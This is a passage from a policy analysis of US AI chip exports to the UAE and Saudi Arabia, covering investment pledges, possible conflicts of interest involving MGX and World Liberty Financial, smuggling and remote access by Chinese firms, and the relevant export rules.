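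How much the requirement achieves depends on how investments are counted. If an Emirati fund owns a tenth of a 1,000 MW American data center, it could claim credit for the full 1,000 MW or only for its 100 MW share. An investment may also add no capacity if it buys existing data centers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, joined a group that bought the American company Aligned Data Centers in a deal valuing it at about $40 billion. The purchase itself added no computing power, though later expansion would. Lawfare recommended matching money instead of capacity, with Gulf funding for American AI infrastructure on a par with American AI investment in the Gulf.

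### From pledges to money spent

A pledge is a statement of intent that a government can usually abandon without penalty. A commitment is firmer, typically a signed contract for a particular asset. Actual spending can fall short of both because projects are delayed or cancelled. Emirates Global Aluminium, for example, has announced a $4 billion smelter in Oklahoma but will spend the money gradually as construction proceeds.

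The fullest public list of Emirati deals is in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026), which counts more than $100 billion in the year after Trump's visit. The council promotes trade between the two countries, and its total combines investments, purchases and other deals. Orders for Boeing aircraft by three Emirati airlines come to $65.5 billion. Airlines pay most of the price on delivery, which can be many years away, and they might have bought many of the planes anyway. The list also includes American projects in the UAE, such as Microsoft's plan to invest $15.2 billion.

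Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. In June 2026 the two governments reviewed progress that had exceeded first-year targets, according to a UAE state news agency report carried by Emirates 24|7 (*UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors*, 2026). The UAE's ambassador repeated the claim in October but disclosed neither the targets nor an itemized total (EconoTimes, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, so a first year of slightly more than $100 billion would be ahead of target only if the target was well below that average or if officials count deals that the council left out.

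The pledge appears ambitious compared with recent investment. Foreign investors spent $232.2 billion in 2025 to acquire, establish or expand American businesses, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States* (2026). The UAE's pledge averages $140 billion a year, or 60 percent of that total. The comparison is imperfect because the pledge also covers purchases of goods, which the bureau does not count as investment. Patterson also cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf sovereign funds, from several countries, invested $119 billion worldwide in 2025. To meet its pledge, the UAE would have to spend more than that each year, on average, in the United States alone.

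The White House's list of $9.6 trillion in foreign and corporate investments counts such promises generously. PolitiFact found that the list included long-term aspirations and future product purchases. Bloomberg Economics classed $7 trillion of the total as real investment pledges, though these are still promises rather than completed investments.

### The claim of $1 trillion in direct investment

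The July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register puts the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Direct investment means owning at least 10 percent of a business's voting shares. Official statistics do not support the rule's figure. The largest direct investor in 2025 was Japan, with $776.3 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the rule were right, the UAE would rank first by more than $200 billion.

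The bureau's ranking uses the country of the immediate foreign parent company, so Emirati money that passes through a Dutch holding company counts as Dutch. The ranking could therefore miss a good deal of Emirati ownership, but it would have to miss an extraordinary amount for the rule's figure to be correct.

The figure more likely covers investments of every kind. The UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* says that Emirati investments in the United States surpass $1 trillion, but does not call them direct. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Emirati officials used the same number at a New York event in November 2026.

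Even the broader claim is hard to check. The U.S. Treasury (2026) puts the UAE's portfolio holdings of American stocks and bonds at $333 billion in June 2025. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the country's largest fund, has roughly half a trillion dollars in the United States, according to AGBI. Investments in private companies and property, along with shares held through other countries, could explain why the fund's total exceeds the Treasury's figure for the whole UAE. They could also bring the national total to $1 trillion, but no official statistic confirms that total.

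The distinction matters because someone who buys Apple shares on the stock exchange normally pays another shareholder, not Apple, while someone who builds a factory pays for new construction and jobs. The rule's wording suggests much more of the second kind of investment than the statistics show.

### How much would have come without chip sales

Only investment that depends on the chip sales counts as a benefit of exporting. The UAE made its $1.4 trillion pledge two months before the AI agreement and eight months before the first large chip authorization. Its funds already held hundreds of billions of dollars in American assets. Gulf economies also tend to earn more abroad than they spend there. Patterson expects them to keep investing part of the surplus in the United States whatever happens in the Iran war.

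A connection is still possible despite the timing, because the UAE had needed American licenses for top chips since 2023 and could have made the pledge to improve its chances of getting them. Neil Quilliam, an analyst quoted by AGBI, saw the pledge as a signal that the UAE preferred the United States to China, Russia and India as a strategic partner. If he is right, the UAE's wish for chips could explain why it announced such a large sum, without leading it to spend much more than it otherwise would have.

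There is better evidence that chips affected how quickly the UAE acted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the Commerce Department reportedly authorized sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The July 2026 rule removed most of that pressure by exempting G42 from needing licenses.

No published figure separates the investment that chip exports attracted from the rest. The evidence best fits a modest effect, concentrated in AI projects. Most of the investment in stocks, property and energy would probably have come anyway.

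Even additional investment is worth less to the United States than the announced amount, because the investor receives an asset in return. If a Gulf fund lends an American data center company $5 billion at 6 percent interest when other lenders would charge 8 percent, the company saves $100 million a year but still has to repay the $5 billion. The benefit is greater if the data center could not have found other financing, because its wages, taxes and computing power would then also depend on the Gulf money.

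### Capital, electricity and chips

A data center needs money, electricity and chips, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a company has enough money for 500 MW of data centers, enough chips for 300 MW and grid connections for 200 MW. It can run only 200 MW, and another $10 billion from Abu Dhabi would not increase that in the short term. A Gulf site with 100 MW of available power would let it run 300 MW. After that, chips would be the limit, and every additional chip installed in the Gulf would leave one fewer for sites elsewhere.

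The three shortages also take different amounts of time to relieve. A fund can transfer money in days. A new grid connection can take years, because the utility has to study the extra demand and build substations and power lines. Adding chip supply means building factories, which usually takes even longer.

Gulf money helps most directly by relieving a shortage of capital, but the largest American companies are not short of capital in the ordinary sense. The hyperscalers are expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, more than five times what the seven Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025. Outside money matters more to companies that spend far more than they earn. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Mubadala Capital, part of another Abu Dhabi fund, co-led a $1.375 billion funding round for the data center developer Crusoe.

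Capital has become somewhat tighter even for the largest companies. Meta's share price fell more than 20 percent in a week after it announced a $30 billion bond in October 2025, according to Patterson, who links the fall to worries about the company's finances. Gulf investors can reduce the need for such borrowing. But the war with Iran has cut the region's income from energy and tourism while adding repair and defense costs, so Saudi and other Gulf funds may have less to invest abroad. The UAE may be an exception. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment* reports that the country expects more oil revenue after leaving OPEC, the oil producers' group that limits its members' output, and has said it will reinvest the money.

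Electricity is the harder problem for many American projects. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Gulf investors can help by paying for new power plants, but much of the energy investment on the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's list adds no electricity for American data centers. One Emirati company bought stakes in existing gas pipelines for $2.25 billion, and others have invested in plants that liquefy American gas for export.

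Building in the Gulf avoids the American grid. The UAE has abundant energy, and *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, suggests that the country's growing gas production could give it an advantage in AI. The UAE's government can also coordinate land, permits and power for a project it wants.

The UAE's measured advantage in speed was small, however. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months on average in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model described by Just Security. Some American sites may wait much longer than average, and the difference between the countries may be greater for a gigawatt campus. But on these averages, a six-month delay caused by the war would put the UAE about four months behind the United States.

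The war also raises costs. The same model adds 10 percent to construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital invested, which would be $15 million on a $3 billion data center. With these additions and the six-month delay, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. The modelers consider their assumptions fairly conservative.

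The Abu Dhabi campus shows that the UAE can still build during a war, though more slowly than it planned. In June 2026 Emirates 24|7 reported that the first 500 MW would be operating by the end of the year. By December, Khazna had finished buildings for only 200 MW.

Gulf money and electricity do not quickly relieve a shortage of chips. In late 2026, Gulf money therefore mainly helps AI developers and data center builders that, unlike the hyperscalers, cannot finance themselves. Gulf electricity helps only when chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. If the buyer already has electricity for them elsewhere, shipping them to the Gulf moves computing capacity abroad without adding any.

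### Investment as a source of influence

The main objection to the investment argument is that investors can gain influence over the exporter's decisions. A government that owns part of an American AI company may learn about its plans. It may also gain an ally in Washington, since a company that wants more Gulf money has a reason to oppose rules that would anger Gulf governments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review many foreign purchases for security risks, but it does not control what American companies lobby for.

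MGX illustrates the concern because it has invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the eight American companies that the July 2026 rule exempts from license requirements for chips going to the UAE. MGX and Oracle, another of the eight, also each own 15 percent of TikTok's new American joint venture. OpenAI, xAI and Oracle have their own commercial reasons to want data centers in the UAE, so these financial ties do not prove that MGX influenced them.

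Investment can also make the investor more cautious. Assets in the United States are subject to American courts and sanctions, as when Washington froze about $12 billion in Iranian government assets in 1979. A fund cannot quickly sell a large stake in a private company without accepting a lower price. A government with half a trillion dollars invested in the United States therefore has much to lose from a serious dispute, which provides some protection against the misuse of chips.

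This defense does not cover payments to officials or their families. A data center in Texas benefits American workers and taxpayers, even if it gives its owner some influence. When money goes to an official's family business, the official may gain from a policy that harms the country.

### MGX and World Liberty Financial

The best-known example involves World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that members of the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. World Liberty issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A buyer pays a dollar for each token, and the issuer holds that dollar in reserve, usually in cash or short-term government debt.

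In 2025 MGX used USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance received the tokens and could redeem them for dollars, so the $2 billion was not a payment to World Liberty. But a stablecoin issuer can earn interest on its reserves for as long as someone holds the tokens. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. The deal also gave USD1 a very large customer.

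A company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, who also oversees MGX, reportedly bought 49 percent of World Liberty in a separate transaction. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council lists the Aqua1 Foundation's purchase of $100 million in World Liberty tokens among its examples of growing investment between the two countries.

BIS said in the July 2026 rule that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX did not become an approved entity, so it still needs licenses. BIS gave no specific reason in the rule for favoring MGX.

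Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt", according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake. She asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the head of BIS to testify. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) had already argued that the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses let foreign governments secretly enrich the president.

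The Commerce Department cited the defense partnership and the UAE's help against Iran. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. After the stake became public in early 2026, World Liberty said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had taken part in the sale and that it had nothing to do with chip policy. Trump said his sons handled the business and that he had not known about the investment.

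| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| MGX used USD1 for its $2 billion Binance investment | Documented |
| A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty | Press reports; World Liberty has defended the deal |
| Trump made $263 million from that sale | Warren's account of his financial disclosure |
| BIS plans to treat MGX's license applications favorably | Documented in the rule |
| The payments influenced chip policy | Inferred from timing and from who benefited |

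CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the dealings with World Liberty had influenced it. But officials would be unlikely to state such a motive in a published regulation, so its absence is only weak evidence that the dealings had no influence. The timing doesn't strongly suggest influence either, because the administration favored chip exports to several countries.

In November 2025 the Saudi company Humain received the same allowance as G42, although no one has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. This suggests that the UAE did not need such a stake to get its first large authorization. The comparison is imperfect because the Saudi sovereign fund had earlier invested $2 billion with a firm owned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

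The July 2026 rule favored the UAE alone. The country's part in the war could explain its higher status, but it does not obviously explain special treatment for MGX, an investment company. MGX's large stakes in American AI companies could explain that treatment, since the administration wants to encourage such investment. Its business with World Liberty could also explain it. The public record does not show which of these mattered to BIS.

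## How chips or computing time can reach a rival

A chip sale is worth much less to the United States if China ends up using the chips. They can be diverted to China, which breaks US export law, or Chinese companies can use them remotely, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

### How smugglers move chips

Nvidia often does not know who ends up with its chips. It sells them to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centers or cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Resellers and freight companies may also handle the servers, and each seller checks mainly its own customer.

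Smugglers often start with a shell buyer, a company that exists mostly on paper and hides the real customer. The company might order servers from a seller that follows every rule, and say they will stay in a data center in Malaysia. After delivery, it re-exports them to China, sometimes through another country and with false descriptions on the shipping documents.

In trade records, C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese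 government and defense industry.

Once the chips reach China, dealers can sell them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although such figures are unreliable.

### The largest cases

In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers held about 80,000 Nvidia chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. They give no definite figure for the rest, but say that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that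 most went to China. These were still allegations when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. A plea deal in the case of Hao Global, a Texas company, covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Another case concerns 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and a company called Janford Realtor. CyberScoop reported in April 2026 that federal prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

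The second-largest case on Epoch's list has not led to a conviction. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage or in places Nvidia did not visit. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

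Supermicro accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch's list of known smuggling cases, and Megaspeed for almost 40 percent, so the total depends heavily on two sets of allegations.

### How much smuggling goes unseen

The known cases had added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the true total was about 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that it was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and three-quarters of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

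Epoch reached this result by combining two estimates. The first starts from the known cases, reduces them to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and then adds undetected smuggling. In a simplified example, if half of the 300,000 reached China and the authorities and reporters had detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch considers this whole range of detection rates plausible, which is the main reason its estimate is so uncertain.

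The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a middle figure of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

Earlier estimates are broadly similar. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, because an error in the assumed number of dealers could affect all three estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch used the CNAS method for its own estimate of the Chinese market.

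Customs statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to hide the servers and importers in China have little reason to. But customs offices differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country, so smuggling may not explain all of the $3.2 billion gap.

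No Emirati or Saudi state-backed company appears in the larger cases on Epoch's list. This is weak evidence that selling chips to the Gulf is safe, because the Commerce Department authorized the first large sales to G42 and Humain only in November 2025, and Epoch's data end a few weeks later.

### What Huang told the Senate

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia chips to China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

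Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia grew more suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over his earlier denials, and that he replied, "It was not a lie." He said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

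The admission matters because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying smuggling. It does little to narrow the estimate of how many chips were smuggled, since Huang's evidence fits both ends of Epoch's range. It also shows that a manufacturer can do little after a sale. Nvidia could refuse Megaspeed's next order, but it could not recover the chips Megaspeed already had.

### Are large racks easy to count?

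Supporters of the Gulf sales say diversion from a large data center would be obvious. David Sacks argued in June 2025 that advanced chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so they don't fit in a briefcase. An inspector could visit the data center and count them.

There is a good argument that chips would be hard to remove unnoticed from a finished data center with known racks. G42's 2025 allowance of 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks of 72 GPUs, which a small team could check in a day or two. Inspectors could check a much larger site by sampling. If 1 percent of 7,000 racks were missing, an inspector who checked 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing rack (1 − 0.99^300). The racks also need special cooling and a lot of power, so moving them to another data center takes planning and skilled staff.

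Counting chips works less well before they are installed. A company can claim that missing servers are in a warehouse or on their way, and disproving this may take months. The servers that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia inspect were still in boxes.

Many advanced chips also come in smaller machines. Epoch thinks B200s, which companies usually install in servers of eight, made up half the chips in the Supermicro case and most of those missing at Megaspeed. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, and a truck can carry dozens. A buyer with 5,000 chips spread over several rented buildings is harder to check than one with 35,000 in a single hall.

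Counting the chips also requires the buyer's cooperation. G42 and the American cloud companies in Abu Dhabi have strong reasons to admit inspectors because they want more chips, but a small reseller that plans to close after one large order does not. Some government agencies on the UAE's list of approved entities may not want foreigners inside their secure buildings.

Counting racks shows where the chips are but not who is using them. An inspector could find every rack in place while a company in Shanghai remotely trained a model on half of them.

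### Using chips without possessing them

A company that rents computing power sends its program and data to a data center, where the chips do the calculations. When training ends, the company downloads the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Even if it took three months to train, the company could download it to China in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

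The customer can also carry the data by hand. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarized, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects several larger cases:

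- INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.
- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company.

Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. At 40 percent of full speed, 2,300 Blackwell chips would need about 17 months for a training run of 10^26 operations, which is too slow to compete with the leading developers. Tencent's 15,000 chips could finish the same run in about three months. Remote access can therefore support training at this scale, at least for the largest Chinese companies.

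These cases are in Southeast Asia and Japan, not the Gulf. The nearest Gulf example is a Tom's Hardware report that Chinese AI companies had begun negotiating to rent systems with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The negotiations suggest that Chinese companies would consider renting there if the hardware were available and the law allowed it. They do not show that any company gained access, and "the Middle East" could mean countries other than the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

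Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests estimating it from demand. It estimates that Chinese AI services and research need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so any shortfall in chips inside China would indicate how much companies rent abroad. The method is still too rough to be useful, because the low and high ends of Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million.

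Remote access is less dangerous than diversion in some ways. A data center's owner can close a customer's account, but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. Tan notes that American intelligence agencies can also collect information from US cloud companies about foreign customers, which may show them what Chinese developers are doing. Some military uses, such as guiding an autonomous weapon, also need the chips to be physically present.

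In other ways, cloud access is a larger problem than smuggling. Smugglers deliver chips in batches to many buyers, who may struggle to combine them, while a cloud company can offer thousands of the newest chips in one working cluster. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, which gives them some of the security of ownership.

### What US law covers

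Until November 2026, US export law dealt mainly with who received the chips. A company headquartered in China needed a license to receive them anywhere in the world, but it generally did not need one to rent them from a non-Chinese owner. Exceptions applied to certain users, such as companies under US sanctions, and to certain purposes.

Some exporters doubted whether even the rule on receiving chips still applied, because the unenforced diffusion rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the rule still applied.

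Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the guidance let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing chips already in place until BIS gave further notice. The guidance did not restrict rental. If an Emirati company owned the chips and Alibaba paid for time on them, the requirement did not apply because the owner was not Chinese.

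The November 2026 rule closed much of this gap by requiring licenses for chips that go to foreign data centers renting significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That is roughly 760 H100s, or at most 300 of the GPUs used in GB300 systems, which would fill about four racks. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster was several times larger than the threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

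The next table applies the law to a Chinese company in four situations.

| What the Chinese company does | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys top chips for its own data center in Dubai | License required | License required |
| Rents 2,000 GB300 GPUs from an Emirati company | Generally allowed | License required for the data center's chips |
| Rents 100 GB300 GPUs from an Emirati company | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
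| Rents GPUs in a data center in Texas | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |

The last row shows the largest remaining gap. BIS controls exports, and a sale to an American data center is not an export, even if a Chinese company later uses the chips from Beijing. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both Biden and Trump. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because Washington can watch them more easily in the United States, but the November rule gives them a reason to reconsider. A bill in Congress would extend export law to remote access.

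The threshold also leaves some room for evasion. A Chinese company could rent a little less than the limit from each of several data centers, or rent through a shell company in another country. Slow connections between distant data centers would make it hard to train one large model this way, but would matter less for running finished models for many users. BIS requires data centers to look into who owns and controls their customers, but much of the checking will fall to cloud companies, which lose business when they find a problem.

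The rule applies to data centers generally, so the exemption that lets G42 receive chips without individual licenses does not appear to let it rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American operators need the same scrutiny, because American ownership of a data center has not kept Chinese companies from using it when the law allowed them to. SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is the largest customer of Oracle, one of the approved entities in the UAE.

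### Hosts that help, ignore or miss a leak

The cases so far do not suggest that partner states' partly aligned interests were the main cause of leaks. Supermicro and Hao Global are American companies, and Tencent legally rented its chips through a company in Japan, a close American ally. Smugglers operated where they could find buyers and sellers who would help them, and Chinese cloud customers rented where capacity was available.

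The host government's aims matter more once a leak has begun. A government that wants to stop the leak will investigate reports of missing chips or suspicious customers, while one with other aims may ignore them or help hide the leak.

| Host government | Likely leak | What a count of racks would show | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot police its companies | Smugglers take servers before installation | Missing chips, perhaps too late | More inspectors and better shipping records |
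| Looks away | Local companies rent to hidden Chinese customers | Nothing missing | Penalties that make ignorance expensive |
| Connives | Officials arrange secret access and protect it | Nothing missing | Outside checks on usage and a believable threat to stop sales |

Malaysia has shown signs of both a limited ability to monitor chip shipments and a reluctance to look closely. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules. This suggests that the government wanted to act but lacked the means. However, Malaysian officials could have noticed the large gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade statistics. They may have been slow to look because data centers bring investment and jobs.

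A host state willing to help a rival secretly would probably rather sell it remote access than divert chips to it. Under the reward and penalty assumed in the earlier example, a self-interested state would refuse a rival secret access only if it saw more than a 5 percent chance that Washington would catch and punish it. If that state thought Washington had a 50 percent chance of noticing missing racks but only a 3 percent chance of noticing a hidden customer, it would keep every rack in place and sell the computing time.

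Such a state could also defeat many of the usual checks. A private cloud company that lies about its customers risks being exposed by the police, tax inspectors or its own employees. If the government is part of the scheme, it can supply false company records and discourage employees from talking. The same company might be quite safe to sell to in a country whose government wanted to catch it lying.

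The risk that China gains access to American chips in the UAE depends partly on who runs them. Under the reported 2025 plan, American companies would receive most of the chips. Emirati officials would find it hard to give China secret access to computers run by Microsoft or Oracle. This would be easier with G42's share, because the company's chairman is a senior Emirati official. G42's past work with Huawei is a reason to check its share carefully, but it is not evidence that the company has given Chinese customers access to its American chips.

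Saudi Arabia's position is similar. Humain must find its own customers for much of its planned capacity. If American and European customers are slow to sign up, it will face more pressure to accept customers whose ownership is unclear. This pressure could lead a government to overlook unclear ownership even if it had no wish to help China.

### Direct sales to China

The United States now sells advanced chips to China itself, which is the strongest argument against worrying about diversion. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips legally, diversion from Abu Dhabi may add little to what they already have.

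The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It replaced a presumption of denial, under which BIS would refuse an application unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

- The exports must not delay orders from American customers.
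- The computing power of a product's exports to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers in the same product.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must not be a military user or give one remote access.
- The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The change does not apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS would consider an application from Alibaba for H200s in a Hangzhou data center on its merits, but would still presume that it should refuse one for the same chips in Dubai. This makes little sense if the only aim is to limit Alibaba's computing power, though it keeps partner states' supplies separate from China's.

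IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips into China. The Commerce Department had approved close to that number, 879,000, by the end of May 2026, but deliveries are much less certain. Huang said in March that Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers, according to a photo caption in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). But Beijing has pushed Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and Tan describes its response to the H200 offer as lukewarm.

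If China received every approved chip, small leaks from the Gulf would matter much less. Suppose smugglers took a tenth of G42's 2025 allowance. Those 3,500 chips would equal about 8,750 H100s, or 1 percent of the approved total if all the approved chips were H200s. It would be hard to argue that an extra 1 percent posed a serious danger if the approved sales did not.

Legal sales may also reduce smuggling, because some customers who can buy an H200 legally will not pay a dealer extra for a smuggled one. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch cites.

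The argument is weaker for newer chips. BIS still presumes it should refuse sales of the much faster GB300 systems to China. The most popular smuggled chip in the Financial Times investigation was the B200, which is also well above the limit. In November 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure Nvidia computing power overseas before new US restrictions, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). They either could not get enough H200s at home or wanted better chips.

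Legal sales also give BIS some control over who buys the chips, whereas smugglers sell to anyone who can pay. BIS can refuse a military laboratory and approve a shopping website, although it may struggle to check which kind of buyer is using the chips once they are in China. At the Senate hearing, Huang defended Nvidia's view that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, but the purchases that C4ADS found suggest that institutions close to the defense industry still want it.

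The amount of computing power matters most. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 320,000 GB300 GPUs, equal in computing power to 800,000 H100s. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of it, they would gain the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. That is more than a fifth of all the computing power Washington had approved for China by May 2026, and it would come from newer chips already connected in a cluster.

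## What the host state gains: its own use of the chips, and leverage over the exporter

Even if no chips or computing time reach China, the host government can use the hardware for aims that Washington does not share. It may also gain leverage over the United States, because American companies will depend on land, electricity and buildings that it controls. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the Gulf states were a concern even "without the China component", because they are not democracies and have a history of surveillance and human rights abuses.

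### What different numbers of chips make possible

The day after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed thresholds for judging the Gulf deals in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. They thought more than 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build data centers for training the most advanced models, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

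These thresholds compare the Gulf with the leading AI developers, whose data centers have since grown. The largest single site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the largest site in December 2026 has about 1.7 million, and the Carnegie threshold of 400,000, which was above the record in mid-2025, is now about a quarter of it.

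The table below shows what several amounts of computing power could do in late 2026, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of full speed. A training run of 10^27 operations is probably about twice as large as the biggest run of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | GB300 GPUs | Time for a run of 10^27 operations | Share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 19 months | 3% |
| 87,500 (G42's 2025 allowance) | 35,000 | 11 months | 5% |
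| 400,000 | 160,000 | 10 weeks | 24% |
| 1.7 million | 680,000 | 2.5 weeks | 100% |

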